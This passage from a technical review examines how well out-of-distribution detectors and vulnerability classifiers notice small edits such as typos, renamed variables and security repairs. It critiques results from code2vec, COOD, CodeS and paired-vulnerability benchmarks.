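The advantage disappears if the attack continues past the boundary. If it kept replacing words until the text reached 4, the embedding would lie in the middle of the wrong class and look normal. An attacker who knows the detector is an even harder test, because the search can discard every edit that the detector would flag.

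The benchmark also mixes detecting edits with detecting classifier errors. For every adversarial text in it, the classifier got the original right and the edited version wrong, while it classifies most of the clean texts correctly. If the classifier is right on 92% of clean texts, a score that identified errors perfectly but carried no other information about edits would have an AUROC of 0.96 for detecting edits.

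Failed attacks would help separate the two targets, since they are edited texts that the model still classifies correctly. Yoo and colleagues note that including them would make the test harder and perhaps more realistic.

### One edit or many

The autoencoder score, the Mahalanobis distance and, more weakly, entropy all separate clean and misspelled stories better at a misspelling rate of 80% than at 20%. Perplexity also rises as typos accumulate, at least when averaged over a dataset. In the 2021 experiments, perplexity and confidence failed to detect misspellings when only one word was misspelled, with AUROCs of 0.439 and 0.577 respectively.

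The TinyStories results allow a rough estimate of how the autoencoder score would do with so few typos. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.815 corresponds to a shift of 1.27 standard deviations. In a 200-word story this takes 40 misspelled words. If each contributes equally:

| Misspelled words out of 200 | Shift in standard deviations | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
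| 2 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 1.27 | 0.815 (measured) |

The assumption of equal contributions is crude, but it fits the other measurement fairly well. It predicts an AUROC above 0.999 for 160 misspelled words, and the measured value is 0.999. One or two typos would be almost undetectable with this score. Entropy would do even worse, since 40 typos shift it by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

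Models start making more errors well before the typos become easy to detect. Suresh and colleagues found that typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the MMLU exam from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell to 74.9%, a drop more than half as large as the one it had with typos in 75% of the words.

Some of this loss may come from altering questions that the models had memorised. On a version of the exam designed to avoid memorised questions, Llama lost only 7.4 points even at 75%. But recognising a typo doesn't always prevent an error. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had recognised the typos.

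## Experiments on code classifiers

The size of an edit predicts its effect even less well in code than in prose. In one Java function that sorts a list of numbers, the list's name, `array`, appears in nine places. Changing all nine to `ttypes` doesn't affect what the function does, but changing a single `>` to `<` reverses the sort order.

Renaming a variable can change a code classifier's answer, even though the code still does the same thing. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) attacked code2vec, a neural network that predicts a function's name from its body. For one sorting function, code2vec predicted `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, with a probability of 99.97%. A detector that uses the largest predicted probability as its score would therefore rate the edited function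 as slightly more in-distribution than the original.

Programmers can check code, unlike prose, by compiling it and running its tests. But a consistently renamed variable passes both checks, and so does a wrong operator if no test covers it.

Most experiments on code classifiers don't involve small edits. They compare whole programs from different sources, and detectors often struggle even with those.

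### New releases, projects and authors

Li, Chen and Yang (2021), in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, tested five scores on Java code from seven open-source projects. They studied three kinds of shift:

- **Time.** The training code came from releases around November 2013, and the test code from releases in 2016, 2019 and 2021.
- **Project.** The training code came from one project and the test code from another. There were three such pairs.
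- **Author.** All the code came from the search engine Elasticsearch, but one programmer wrote the training files and three others wrote the test files.

Each shift replaces one collection of files with another, so the differences are usually far larger than a small edit. The time shift is an exception. Most files in a project stay the same from one release to the next, so no detector can tell the new copies of those files from the old ones.

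Three of the five scores were the largest probability, the same score after temperature scaling, and Monte Carlo dropout. The fourth, model mutation, makes small random changes to the trained network, such as shuffling some of its weights, and counts how often its answer changes. The fifth, Dissector, trains extra classifiers on the network's intermediate layers and checks whether they support its final answer.

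These are the AUROCs for telling shifted code from normal code with code2vec:

| Shift | Accuracy, normal → shifted | Largest probability | Dropout | Model mutation | Dissector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases from 2021 | 30.0% → 29.1% | 0.514 | 0.516 | 0.505 | 0.509 |
| Spring to Gradle | 28.5% → 27.3% | 0.510 | 0.540 | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Hibernate to Hadoop | 55.0% → 28.4% | 0.625 | 0.679 | 0.611 | 0.657 |
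| Presto to Elasticsearch | 47.4% → 20.1% | 0.493 | 0.587 | 0.552 | 0.579 |
| Author with similar style | 45.7% → 45.2% | 0.508 | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.509 |
| Author with different style | 45.7% → 23.3% | 0.601 | 0.592 | 0.536 | 0.585 |

Li and colleagues concluded that detection improves as the shift grows. The results roughly support this, since every score performs close to chance when accuracy barely changes. But the Hadoop and Elasticsearch shifts reduced accuracy by similar amounts, and all four scores detected the Hadoop shift clearly better.

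They also concluded that Dissector is insensitive to shifts in code. That seems too harsh for code2vec, where Dissector's 0.657 on Hadoop was the second-best result. The conclusion fits their other model better, a small network that fills in missing code, on which Dissector never exceeded 0.551.

Model mutation did comparatively well on the small network, reaching 0.599 and 0.597 for two of the three authors, where no other score exceeded 0.532. But its results were erratic. It scored 0.499 for the third author, and across the three later sets of releases it fell from 0.550 to 0.431 as the code got further from the training data.

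The same scores were much better at predicting errors than at telling projects apart. On unseen code from Hibernate, Dissector separated code2vec's correct predictions from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.936, but its AUROC for distinguishing Hibernate code from Hadoop code was only 0.657.

One reason for the gap is that code2vec was often wrong on normal code too. For the author with a different style, a score that identified every wrong answer but carried no other information would flag 76.7% of the shifted functions and 54.3% of the normal ones, giving an AUROC of 0.61. The model's largest predicted probability already reached an AUROC of 0.60, so a better error predictor would hardly have helped to detect the new author.

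### Programs selected for being unusual

In *CodeS*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from solutions to programming-contest problems in Java and Python. The classifier identifies which problem a program solves. The three datasets cover 75 problems in Python, 250 in Java and 800 in Python.

Three of the shifts occur naturally, when programs solve new problems, come from new programmers or have later dates. Only the smallest dataset has dates. The other two shifts depend on how a model represents code. For the token shift, Hu and colleagues counted the names, operators and punctuation marks in all solutions to a problem, and set aside programs with an unusual mixture. For the syntax-tree shift, they set aside the solutions whose grammatical structure differed most from the others on average.

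They tested four detectors on one convolutional network. ODIN is a version of the largest probability with temperature scaling, and outlier exposure retrains the network with a special loss to recognise outliers. These are the results for the 75 Python problems, on which the network was about 97% accurate before any shift:

| Shift | Accuracy after shift | Largest probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Outlier exposure |
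|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 97.0% | 0.502 | 0.628 | 0.491 | 0.496 |
| New problems | 0% | 0.913 | 0.614 | 0.705 | 0.611 |
| New programmers | 96.5% | 0.482 | 0.832 | 0.502 | 0.483 |
| Later dates | 92.6% | 0.579 | 0.768 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Unusual tokens | 61.0% | 0.828 | 0.712 | 0.567 | 0.526 |
| Unusual syntax trees | 71.2% | 0.779 | 0.704 | 0.578 | 0.578 |

The accuracy on new problems is zero by construction, because the right answer isn't among the network's options.

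The first row casts doubt on ODIN's high AUROC of 0.832 for new programmers. A random split creates no distribution shift, so a detector's AUROC should be 0.5. With about 10,000 programs on each side, chance would rarely move it by more than 0.01. ODIN got 0.628 on this split and 0.376 on a random split of the 800 Python problems, so something other than distribution shift must have affected its scores.

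The largest probability was the only score that detected new problems well on all three datasets, with AUROCs of 0.810 on the Java problems and 0.789 on the 800 Python problems. It did worse on unusual tokens (0.687 and 0.645) and on unusual syntax trees (0.603 and 0.497). The syntax-tree shift on the 800 Python problems also hardly changed the classifier's accuracy, which was 77.9% before and 77.8% after.

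Hu and colleagues concluded that the more elaborate detectors, designed for images and text, don't transfer to code. They tested these detectors on only one small network, which is weak support for so broad a claim. Pretrained models were much more accurate under the shifts. On the 800 Python problems, they correctly classified more than 88% of programs with unusual tokens, compared with 54% for the convolutional network. The detectors might also have worked better on the pretrained models' hidden states.

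The successor to this benchmark, *CodeS+* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes that explanation less likely. *CodeS+* tested several pretrained code models and again found that detectors from other fields don't generalise to code. Fine-tuning on selected examples was of limited help in reducing the loss of accuracy.

Shi and colleagues added finer shifts based on program complexity, such as the number of nodes in a program's control-flow graph, which shows the paths that execution can take. A bounds check adds a branch to this graph, so the measure responds to some small edits. But the shift still compares groups of programs with different complexity, and two independent solutions to the same problem can differ in nearly every line. A detector that fails on such programs is unlikely to notice one extra branch.

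### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure did badly in CodeS, but a similar method gave almost perfect results in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*. The 2021 paper trains a classifier on both normal code and outliers, with a penalty that pushes the energies of the two groups apart.

One experiment used a classifier that identifies which of 104 problems a C program solves. The outliers were C programs from Project CodeNet, a large collection that also supplied two of the CodeS datasets. Another experiment used models that suggest names for Java functions, with Java programs from CodeNet as outliers. The table shows the AUROCs for two of the networks, a transformer and TBCNN, which reads the syntax tree:

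| Task and network | Largest probability | Mahalanobis | Energy, ordinary training | Energy, special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the problem, TBCNN | 0.147 | 0.437 | 0.741 | 0.9995 |
| Identify the problem, transformer | 0.209 | 0.455 | 0.740 | 0.9997 |
| Name the function, TBCNN | 0.256 | 0.346 | 0.583 | 0.936 |
| Name the function, transformer | 0.360 | 0.309 | 0.560 | 0.947 |

The shift is again between whole programs, and the test outliers came from the same collection as the training outliers. The results therefore show that a network can learn to recognise CodeNet programs, but not that it would recognise programs from an unfamiliar source, let alone a small edit.

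Using the largest probability as the score did far worse than guessing because the networks were more confident on the outliers than on normal code. For TBCNN on the first task, reversing this score would have given 0.853, better than the energy score without special training.

The training did little harm to accuracy. On the first task, the accuracy of all four networks rose by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. On the function-naming task, three of the five networks lost 1.0 to 1.3 points of F1, and the other two improved.

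The paper also tested small edits that don't affect what the program does: renaming a variable, adding an unused statement, swapping two independent statements, replacing one kind of loop with another, and turning a `switch` into a series of `if` statements. However, it measured only whether the suggested name changed.

| Edit | Changed answers, ordinary training | Changed answers, special training |
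|---|---|---|
| Variable renamed | 20.1% | 16.3% |
| Unused statement added | 21.1% | 16.3% |
| Statements swapped | 20.9% | 16.3% |
| Loop replaced | 23.0% | 16.2% |
| `switch` replaced | 28.0% | 21.3% |

These results are for the transformer. Across all five networks, special training reduced the share of changed answers by an average of about 6 percentage points.

This makes the classifier steadier, but it isn't evidence that energy can be used to detect an edit. An unchanged answer can also be wrong, since none of the networks had an F1 above 49% at naming functions.

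The paper appears to swap the energy limits for normal code and outliers. With one of its combinations of limits, training penalises normal code whose energy is above −5 and outliers whose energy is below −19. If every program had an energy of −10, there would be no penalty, so nothing would push the two groups apart. This may be only a mistake in the text, because the experiments did separate them.

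The other problem is harder to explain, because the paper's case study seems to conflict with its detection results. In the case study, the energy score of one network flagged 64% of the normal test functions as OOD, and removing them raised the F1 for naming the rest from 39.9% to 74.4%. This would make energy a useful error predictor. But the paper also reports that the same network can catch 95% of outliers while flagging 5.3% of normal functions. The threshold in the case study was supposed to maximise the gap between those two rates, so it should have flagged at most about 10% of normal functions.

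### Code paired with comments

Yan and colleagues' 2025 detectors are more relevant to small edits. They take a function and the comment describing it as input, so they can check whether the two match. The in-distribution data are Python and Java functions from GitHub.

The first detector, COOD, learns only from normal comment-code pairs. It uses GraphCodeBERT, a pretrained code model, to turn the comment and the code into separate vectors. In each training batch of 64 pairs, the model has to match every comment to its function and every function to its comment. This contrastive training raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. After training, COOD flags a pair if its similarity is low.

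The second detector, COOD+, also sees a few OOD examples. Yan and colleagues replaced 1% of the training data with examples of each of the four kinds of OOD input, so 4% of the data were OOD. The examples affect training in two ways:

1. The contrastive loss pushes the similarity between OOD code and every comment in the batch below a fixed limit.
2. A small classifier learns to tell normal pairs from OOD pairs. Its input consists of the two vectors, their difference and their sum.

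COOD+ multiplies the classifier's probability that a pair is normal by the similarity, after converting the similarity to a number between 0 and 1.

| OOD input | What differs from normal data | COOD, Python | COOD, Java | COOD+, Python | COOD+, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | The whole source | 0.866 | 0.923 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
| Mismatched pairs | The whole comment | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
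| Shuffled comments | The order of some words | 0.728 | 0.758 | 0.980 | 0.971 |
| Misused variables | One variable in place of another | 0.492 | 0.487 | 0.979 | 0.911 |

For the first kind, Yan and colleagues chose questions and answers of about the same length as the GitHub comments and functions, so that detectors couldn't tell them apart by length. For the third, they shuffled 20% of the eligible words in each comment and kept common words such as "the" in place.

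The misused-variable bugs are the closest to a small edit. A program inserted them into the normal functions, and the resulting code often still compiles. COOD does no better than guessing on these bugs, and neither do six other detectors that use no OOD examples. Those six, which are based on the largest probability, energy or Mahalanobis distance, had AUROCs from 0.466 to 0.539.

COOD's failure is unsurprising. It averages the hidden states of all tokens, so one wrong variable changes the code's vector very little. The comment also still describes the function's purpose. For example, "Returns the largest value" matches a function that compares the wrong two variables almost as well as it matches the correct one.

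The few OOD examples greatly improve detection, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the classifier. On its own, the classifier detects misused variables with AUROCs of 0.957 on Python and 0.941 on Java. The contrastive part alone gets 0.526 and 0.501, even though it was also trained on these examples. On Java, combining the two parts gives an AUROC of 0.911, lower than the classifier alone, presumably because the similarity adds noise. Yan and colleagues combine them because the contrastive part is much better at finding mismatched pairs.

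These results rule out the explanation that COOD fails because the edit is too small to detect. GraphCodeBERT can represent a misused variable well enough for a classifier to find it, at least after fine-tuning with examples. The problem is that COOD relies on similarity to the comment, which is the wrong score for detecting this kind of edit.

It is less clear how well this would work outside the benchmark. The same program produced the bugs for training and testing, so the classifier may have learned to recognize that program's substitutions. Yan and colleagues avoided datasets of real bugs, partly because these lack comments. Security repairs are also small edits, but people write them to fix particular flaws, so they may not resemble the output of a program that swaps variables.

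At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal pairs, COOD+ misses 6.0% of the misused variables in Python and 20.9% in Java. If 100 of 10,000 Python functions contained a misused variable, COOD+ would catch 94 of them and raise about 495 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms would be correct despite an AUROC of 0.979.

Replacing GraphCodeBERT with any of three other code models made little difference to detection. The average AUROC over all four kinds of OOD input stayed between 0.954 and 0.968 on Java and between 0.978 and 0.986 on Python. But all four models are small encoders, and similar experiments on generators such as DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama have concentrated on predicting errors.

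### What detection does to code search

Yan and colleagues also tested energy-bounded training with as many OOD examples as COOD+ received. It detected misused variables with AUROCs of 0.948 on Python and 0.923 on Java, the latter slightly higher than COOD+'s. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal pairs, it missed about a quarter of the bugs in each language.

The difference was larger in the model's main task, finding the function that matches a comment. Yan and colleagues measured performance on this task with the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right function's position in the search results. It is 1 if the right function always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

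| Model | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT without a detector | 0.692 | 0.691 |
| COOD | 0.685 | 0.689 |
| COOD+ | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Energy-bounded training | 0.501 | 0.463 |

The energy method needs a classifier, so Yan and colleagues had to turn code search into classifying whether a comment and a function match. The models in the 2021 experiments were already classifiers, and the method lowered their performance by about one point at most. COOD+ is the better choice for code search because it detects OOD pairs without making the search worse.

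Replacing 15% of the test pairs with OOD pairs reduced GraphCodeBERT's search score on Python from 0.692 to 0.659. When COOD+ filtered the test set, its search score rose from 0.657 to 0.731. Removing exactly the OOD pairs would have raised it to 0.702, so COOD+ must also have removed normal pairs that were hard to match.

COOD's results show more clearly that better search results after filtering are evidence of error prediction, and only weak evidence that a detector has found the edited inputs. COOD can't detect misused variables, which made up a third of the OOD pairs, yet filtering with it raised its search score from 0.647 to 0.703. Removing exactly the OOD pairs would have raised the score only to 0.690. COOD flags pairs with low similarity, and the search ranks functions by that same similarity, so filtering removes the pairs on which the search is likely to fail, whether or not they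 are OOD.

### A variable name that doesn't fit

The detectors above reduce a whole function to one or two vectors or a set of logits. Yefet and colleagues instead examined each variable name separately, which avoids diluting the edit in a long function. To change as little as possible, their attack on code2vec either renamed one variable or added one unused variable at the end of the function. The attack used the network's gradients to find a name that would change the prediction.

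The defence rests on the idea that such a name will look out of place. In the sorting function, the attack can make code2vec suggest `escape` by adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, which has nothing to do with sorting. The defence works as follows:

1. Look up the vector that code2vec has learned for each name and literal value in the function.
2. For each variable, measure the distance between its vector and the average vector of all the others.
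3. Take the variable with the largest distance. If the distance is above 2.7, replace the name with a placeholder that means "unknown".

Suppose the vectors for three names lay at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the vector for a fourth lay at 8. The fourth is 6 away from the average of the others, so the defence would hide it. The defence needs no separate reference set, because the rest of the function serves as one.

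Yefet and colleagues compared this check with several alternatives:

| Defence | F1 on unedited functions | Renaming attacks that fail | Unused-variable attacks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Hide the outlying name | 97.9% | 74.4% | 96.7% |
| Hide all variable names | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrain without variable names | 90.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Train on attacked functions as well | 95.0% | 68.8% | 99.3% |

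The test set contains only functions that code2vec originally named correctly, so code2vec's F1 on them is 100% without a defence. Hiding the outlying name lowers this F1 by about 2 points and blocks most attacks. This defence can be applied to an existing model, whereas training on attacked functions takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

The paper reports neither an AUROC nor a false-positive rate, and blocking an attack isn't quite the same as detecting an edit. The small loss of F1 probably understates the false alarms, since code2vec can often name a function correctly without one of its variable names. Hiding all the names lowers F1 by 20 points. If hiding a single name lowered F1 as much, a loss of 2.1 points would mean the defence altered about 10% of unedited functions. Hiding one name presumably does less damage, so the share may well be higher.

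The defence also works better against some target predictions than others. When attackers renamed variables to make code2vec suggest `mergeFrom`, the defence raised the share of failed attacks from 10.4% to almost 100%. For `load`, the share rose only from 55.7% to 60.3%, apparently because the names that lead to `load` are harder to distinguish from ordinary ones.

Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the model but not the defence. An attacker who knew both would probably succeed more often. The check is also unlikely to detect an ordinary renaming, such as `count` to `total`, because both names fit in almost any function that counts something. Such a renaming can still cause an error. When Yefet and colleagues used random names instead of carefully chosen ones, with the same number of attempts per function, they changed code2vec's prediction for about two thirds of the functions.

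The check would have to change for newer code models. Code2vec stores one vector per name, while models such as CodeBERT can split a name into several tokens and adjust their vectors to the surrounding code. COOD+ is untested as a replacement because none of its four kinds of OOD input involves a consistently renamed variable.

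## Vulnerable code and its repaired version

A security repair is often a small edit, but it changes the function's correct label. The vulnerable and repaired versions share most of their text, so a classifier that relies on coding style or on a function's general purpose will label both the same. Ievtushenko and colleagues built their 2026 study entirely from such pairs. They took C and C++ functions from three existing collections and kept those with any of seven kinds of memory and resource errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. After they removed comments, duplicates and pairs with incomplete records, 8,065 of the initial 12,190 pairs remained.

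They tested on 845 of these pairs, divided into five groups:

| Group | Share of test pairs | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.2% | Drawn at random from the same pool |
| Familiar repair | 18.9% | Similar repairs of the same kind of error occur in training |
| New repair | 21.1% | The kind of error occurs in training, but no similar repair does |
| New project | 17.5% | No code from the project occurs in training |
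| Later year | 14.3% | The vulnerability was disclosed in 2024 |

The random and familiar-repair groups count as ID, and the other three as OOD. To decide which repairs were similar, the researchers clustered the changed lines by the short character sequences they contain.

None of the classifiers did well. CodeBERT reached an accuracy of 60.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 61.4% with the contrastive loss, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is more than 50 times as large, reached 62.7%. All three flagged about 40% of the repaired functions as vulnerable.

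### Detecting unfamiliar code

The nearest-neighbour score worked best with whitened layer-3 embeddings from CodeBERT before fine-tuning, using only the nearest training function. With these settings, its AUROC for telling OOD functions from ID ones averaged 0.739 over the three OOD groups.

| Score | Best mean AUROC | Average over all layers and models |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, whitened | 0.739 | 0.613 |
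| Nearest neighbours, not whitened | 0.710 | 0.576 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | 0.547 | 0.513 |

These figures don't measure how well a score detects the repair, because the two members of a pair are always both positives or both negatives. A score that was identical within every pair could still reach 0.739. The training data contain one repaired function for every vulnerable one, so a repair doesn't make a function OOD in this dataset.

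Ievtushenko and colleagues say the Mahalanobis distance did badly because vulnerable code forms many separate clusters. This is plausible, since nearest neighbours did much better even without whitening, but using the full covariance matrix might also have improved the Mahalanobis results.

The number of neighbours mattered more than whitening. The best mean AUROC fell from 0.739 with one neighbour to 0.676 with 10 and 0.598 with 100. A function seems to count as familiar if it resembles even one training example. Near copies might explain part of this, since the researchers removed only exact duplicates, and a random test function can closely resemble a training function from the same project.

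The choice of layer had less effect. From layer 1 to layer 12, the best mean AUROC stayed between 0.700 and 0.739, and layers 3 to 5 were nearly equal. The best layer depended on the shift. New repairs were easiest to detect at layer 10, with an AUROC of 0.718.

Ievtushenko and colleagues attribute the lower scores of the last layers to feature collapse during fine-tuning. The evidence for this is thin, because the best score was almost the same without fine-tuning (0.739) as with it (0.735), and the figure for each layer is the best over all versions of CodeBERT, including the one that was never fine-tuned.

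Layer 0 had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 because the score uses only the marker at the start of the input. At layer 0 the marker's vector hasn't yet mixed with the rest of the input, so it is the same for every function and all distances are tied. The AUROC would be 0.5 whatever the embeddings of the other tokens contained, so it isn't evidence for the paper's interpretation that token embeddings contain no information about the shift.

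The layer and the number of neighbours appear to have been chosen on the test groups. The paper ranks the settings by their mean AUROC on the three OOD groups and mentions no validation set. The 13 layers, eight neighbourhood sizes, three versions of CodeBERT and embeddings with or without whitening give more than 600 settings, so 0.739 is probably somewhat too high. Choosing the layer probably added little bias, because adjacent layers scored almost the same.

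### Distance as a warning of errors

To test whether distance predicts the classifier's errors, Ievtushenko and colleagues sorted the test functions by distance into ten bins of 169. The accuracy of CodeBERT with the contrastive loss fell from 83.4% in the nearest bin to 47.9% in the farthest. Yet distance separated errors from correct answers only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.593.

The two results fit together because most of the drop happens at the ends:

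| Functions, from nearest to farthest | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest tenth | 83.4% |
| Next two tenths | 65.7% |
| Next three tenths | 61.9% |
| Next three tenths | 55.2% |
| Farthest tenth | 47.9% |

(The three middle rows are calculated from the accuracies that the paper gives for the nearest 30%, the farthest 40% and the whole test set.)

AUROC compares every error with every correct answer, and about 82% of the errors lie in the middle eight tenths, where accuracy falls by only about 10 points. The AUROC calculated from just these five rows is 0.60, almost the reported value. Rejecting everything in even the farthest bin would discard about 81 correct answers along with 88 errors.

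Distance is more useful for finding a small set of answers to trust. In the nearest bin, about one answer in six is wrong, compared with almost two in five overall.

The researchers also tested whether CodeBERT's distances could predict the errors of Qwen2.5-Coder. Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest bin to 53.9% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78. Qwen was therefore overconfident in every bin, and more so on unfamiliar code. Distance ranked Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.556, barely better than guessing. These averages don't show that confidence would rank them worse, because confidence could still separate right from wrong answers within each bin.

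Greater distance from the training data doesn't always mean more errors. Functions from the later year were the farthest, with a mean distance of 0.705, compared with about 0.65 for functions from new projects. But the classifier was right on 57.4% of the later-year functions and only 51.7% of those from new projects.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of vulnerability. It was 72.2% on functions with out-of-bounds writes and 54.2% on functions that use memory after freeing it, although their mean distances were almost the same (0.546 and 0.566). This may be because whether memory has been freed can depend on code far from the repair.

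### The same label for both versions

The classifier labelled both members correctly in 39.5% of the in-distribution pairs. This share fell to 22.5% for new repairs, 19.8% for the later year and 18.9% for new projects. Guessing each label at random would get both right in 25% of pairs. Ievtushenko and colleagues infer from the shares below 25% that the model systematically misreads the repair.

If the model misread repairs, it would often call the vulnerable version safe and the repaired version vulnerable. The published rates make it possible to check how often this happens. The correct labels of a pair always differ, so if exactly one member is right, the model must have given both the same label. Accuracy counts such a pair as half right, which gives:

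share of pairs with the same label = 2 × (accuracy − share with both right)

For new projects this is 2 × (0.517 − 0.189), or about 66%. Adding the reported error rates gives the approximate number of pairs with each outcome:

| Group | Pairs | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New project | 148 | 28 | 52 | 45 | 23 |
| Later year | 121 | 24 | 42 | 49 | 6 |

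Both members of a pair get the same label in about 540 of the 845 test pairs, by far the most common outcome. The main problem is therefore that the repair usually doesn't change the label, rather than that it changes the label in the wrong direction.

The 25% benchmark is misleading because it is only valid if the model answers the two members independently. A model that made the same guess for both members of each pair would get half the functions right but never a whole pair.

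When the model gave the two members of a pair different labels, it labelled both correctly in 24 of 30 pairs from the later year and 28 of 51 pairs from new projects. The result for new projects could easily be chance. The share of fully correct pairs does not show this difference between the two groups.

### False alarms near vulnerable examples

Ievtushenko and colleagues used the fine-tuned classifier's embeddings to sort repaired test functions by their closeness to vulnerable training examples. The classifier flagged 9.4% of the farthest tenth as vulnerable and 58.8% of the closest tenth, though the share did not rise steadily in between. Closeness again separated falsely flagged repairs from correctly cleared ones much less well than these two figures suggest, with an AUROC of at most 0.636. On average, 5.1 of the ten nearest training functions were vulnerable for falsely flagged repairs,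 compared with 4.6 for correctly cleared ones.

The link exists partly because the classifier and the distances come from the same network. If a function is near vulnerable examples, the network already represents it as similar to vulnerable code.

Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest using a function's closeness to vulnerable examples to decide which alarms to recheck. But they analysed only repaired functions, where every alarm is false. Vulnerable functions presumably also tend to lie near vulnerable examples, so an operator who suppressed alarms there could suppress many correct ones.

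### Other collections of pairs

PrimeVul, one of the three sources for the 2026 study, made paired testing common. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) included only pairs that share at least 80% of their text and reported four outcomes for each model: both right, both called vulnerable, both called safe, and the two labels reversed.

Two later studies use the same four outcomes. Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, tested fine-tuned classifiers on 432 pairs from the Linux kernel. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked 68 language models for verdicts on 1,000 pairs from several sources.

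| Model | Test pairs | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | PrimeVul | 1.8% | 11.4% | 86.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | PrimeVul | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| CodeBERT | Linux kernel | 4.9% | 87.5% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| PatchCon | Linux kernel | 32.6% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Pooled | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
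| Claude Opus 4.8 | Pooled | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Pooled | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |

Every model in the table gives both versions the same label in more than half of the pairs. Whether that label is usually "safe" or "vulnerable" depends on the model and its training. CodeBERT labeled nearly everything safe after training on PrimeVul, where vulnerable functions are rare, and nearly everything vulnerable after training on the balanced kernel data.

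Cichoń and Dmitruk compare these outcomes with those of a model that ignores the code and flags each function with a fixed probability p. Such a model gets both members right in p(1 − p) of the pairs and reverses them equally often. GPT-5.2 flagged 88% of functions, and at that rate chance would put about 10% of pairs in each category. It got both members right in 11.1% of pairs but reversed them in only 1.9%. So the repair did affect its answers, usually in the right direction, but only in a small share of pairs.

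For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between correct and reversed pairs was indistinguishable from zero. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both members of a pair the same answer more often than expected if the two answers were independent.

Ranking models by their share of fully correct pairs can also mislead. Qwen3-8B ranks above Claude Opus 4.8 on this measure, although it reversed about six times as many pairs. Opus ranks higher on accuracy over individual functions, which works out at 57.9% for Opus and 54.8% for Qwen3-8B.

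Results on PrimeVul's test pairs remain low. *MiST* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters got 2.8% of pairs fully correct in one test setting and 13.5% in another. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters got 5.2% and 18.2% in the same settings.

A model can get the labels right without finding the flaw. *Beyond True or False* (2026) also checked the explanations of ten language models, and fewer than 30% of responses reasoned correctly about both versions of the same code.

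Models appear much better at detecting vulnerabilities when the safe functions are unrelated to the vulnerable ones. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on such data, without explicit reasoning, flagged repaired functions because they do the same job as the vulnerable originals.

### Does anything inside the model change?

A label changes only if the model's score crosses a threshold, so identical labels don't prove that the edit had no effect on the score. In *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026), CodeBERT's raw embeddings of the vulnerable and repaired PrimeVul functions were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9988, but raw embeddings of unrelated functions can also be very similar.

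The output scores hardly differ on average either. In the kernel experiments of Lu and colleagues, CodeBERT's average score was only 0.0035 higher for the vulnerable version than for the repaired one. But the average difference could also be near zero because the score rises for some repairs and falls for others.

*Mitigating fix reversal* shows that scores in individual pairs do change between the vulnerable and repaired versions, often in the wrong direction. On PrimeVul, CodeBERT and three similar models gave the vulnerable version the higher score in fewer than half of the pairs. CodeBERT did so in only 25.8% of the pairs where the repair lengthened the function by more than 15%.

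Function length explains much of the difficulty in telling vulnerable code from its repaired version. In PrimeVul's training data, 9.38% of the longest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 0.27% of the shortest fifth. A classifier can therefore learn to give longer functions higher vulnerability scores. But 81.1% of repairs make a function longer, so this raises the score of most repaired functions. Adding meaningless comments to the vulnerable version also raised its score.

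The models in those experiments thus responded to the edit but not to the vulnerability it repaired. The explanation may not apply to the results of Ievtushenko and colleagues, who trained only on pairs. If repairs usually lengthen code in their data too, longer functions there are slightly more likely to be safe.

The hidden states of large language models contain more information about a repair than the models' verdicts do. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained linear probes on the hidden states of six open models and tested them on projects the probes hadn't seen. The probes scored the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 81% to 82% of pairs, compared with 50% to 57% for the models' own verdicts, counting ties as half. When pairs were matched for length, the probes reached 78%, compared with 64% for a baseline that uses only code token frequencies.

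Ranking a vulnerable function against its repaired version is easier than scanning code for vulnerabilities, because the probe needs no threshold. The probe's signal also follows the code that a repair adds, so the probe may have learned to recognize added checks but not to detect whether a function still needs one.

### Training on the repair

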